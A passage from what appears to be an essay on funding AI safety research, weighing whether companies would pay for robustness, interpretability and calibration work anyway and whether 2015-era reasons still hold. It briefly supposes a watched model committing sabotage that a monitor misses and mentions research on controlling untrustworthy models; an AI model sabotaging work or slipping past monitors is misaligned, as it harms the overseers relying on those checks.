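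According to each of the lists, rare failures need more work, and interpretability needs new approaches more than further work on existing ones. The lists are weaker evidence about topics they omit, because Open Philanthropy said its choices favoured areas its staff knew well, and Anthropic simply asked its team members for ideas.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Charitable money may add little to robustness research if robustness makes products better, and Open Philanthropy accepted this argument for part of the work. Its *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), the detailed guide to its call for proposals, distinguishes competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues something it should not, from misunderstandings and other mistakes. Open Philanthropy expects developers to fix the mistakes as they make models more capable, so within research on models that break their developers'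 rules, it asked for proposals about competent violations. In CoinRun, that would mean studying the agent that runs past the coin rather than one that gets stuck on an obstacle.

The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of failure can occur together. When a monitor misses an unfamiliar kind of sabotage, it has made an ordinary mistake, and the model being watched has committed a competent violation. And even if more capable models make fewer mistakes, one severe mistake could do great harm before developers fix it.

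According to New Market Pitch, investors fund security, evaluation, control of agents and similar products that solve problems customers already have, which suggests the market will support this work. Security products mostly deal with deliberate attacks. Open Philanthropy was more interested in harmful behaviour that nobody is trying to cause, which customers may not notice until something goes badly wrong.

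Another objection is that this research speeds up AI capability and so brings the dangers closer. Hendrycks considered this for each problem in the 2022 post and found little evidence of it. Most work on detection and calibration takes a finished model and leaves its accuracy unchanged. Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Transparency research had not helped anyone build better models. But misleading text examples written by people did seem to improve language models in general. Hendrycks also advised against using the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, as the main measure of calibration. The score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a researcher could improve it just by making the model more capable.

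Transparency research can now help developers build better products by helping them find faults. Anthropic, for example, has used descriptions of activations to find out why an early version of Claude answered in the wrong language. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes training on human ratings, known as RLHF, as a safety direction that became part of mainstream machine learning. Whether that was good for safety is disputed, but RLHF no longer needs charitable support. Funders can reduce the risk of improving AI products, or of paying for work that companies would do anyway, by choosing research that does little for products, such as estimating failures that customers will almost never see.

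### Do the reasons from 2015 still hold?

One reason was that researchers got little credit for this work. They get much more now that leading conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year. In ETO's broad count, safety articles also average 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. But some newer topics are still rare at conferences, such as controlling models that may be untrustworthy, which had nine papers.

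Progress in transparency is still hard to measure. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author listed the lack of metrics among the criticisms of the field, and Open Philanthropy was still asking for benchmarks three years later. Calibration and detection have had standard measures for years, but these are a weak guide to how models handle inputs that differ from the test data. Theory has also improved, since researchers no longer assume only a single fixed distribution.

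Lack of money is no longer a convincing reason across the field as a whole, but lack of people still is, at least in narrower areas where Arb Research estimates that there are only a few dozen researchers. It has also become harder to argue that others could do the work later, because leaders of several AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research.

Companies' preference for quick benefits has changed least. They now pay for interpretability, guard models and tests because these help with systems already in use. Outsiders cannot easily check how much companies do about failures that have not happened yet. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, but do publish commercially useful safety work. Labs' papers can therefore make safety look like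 a larger part of their research than it is.
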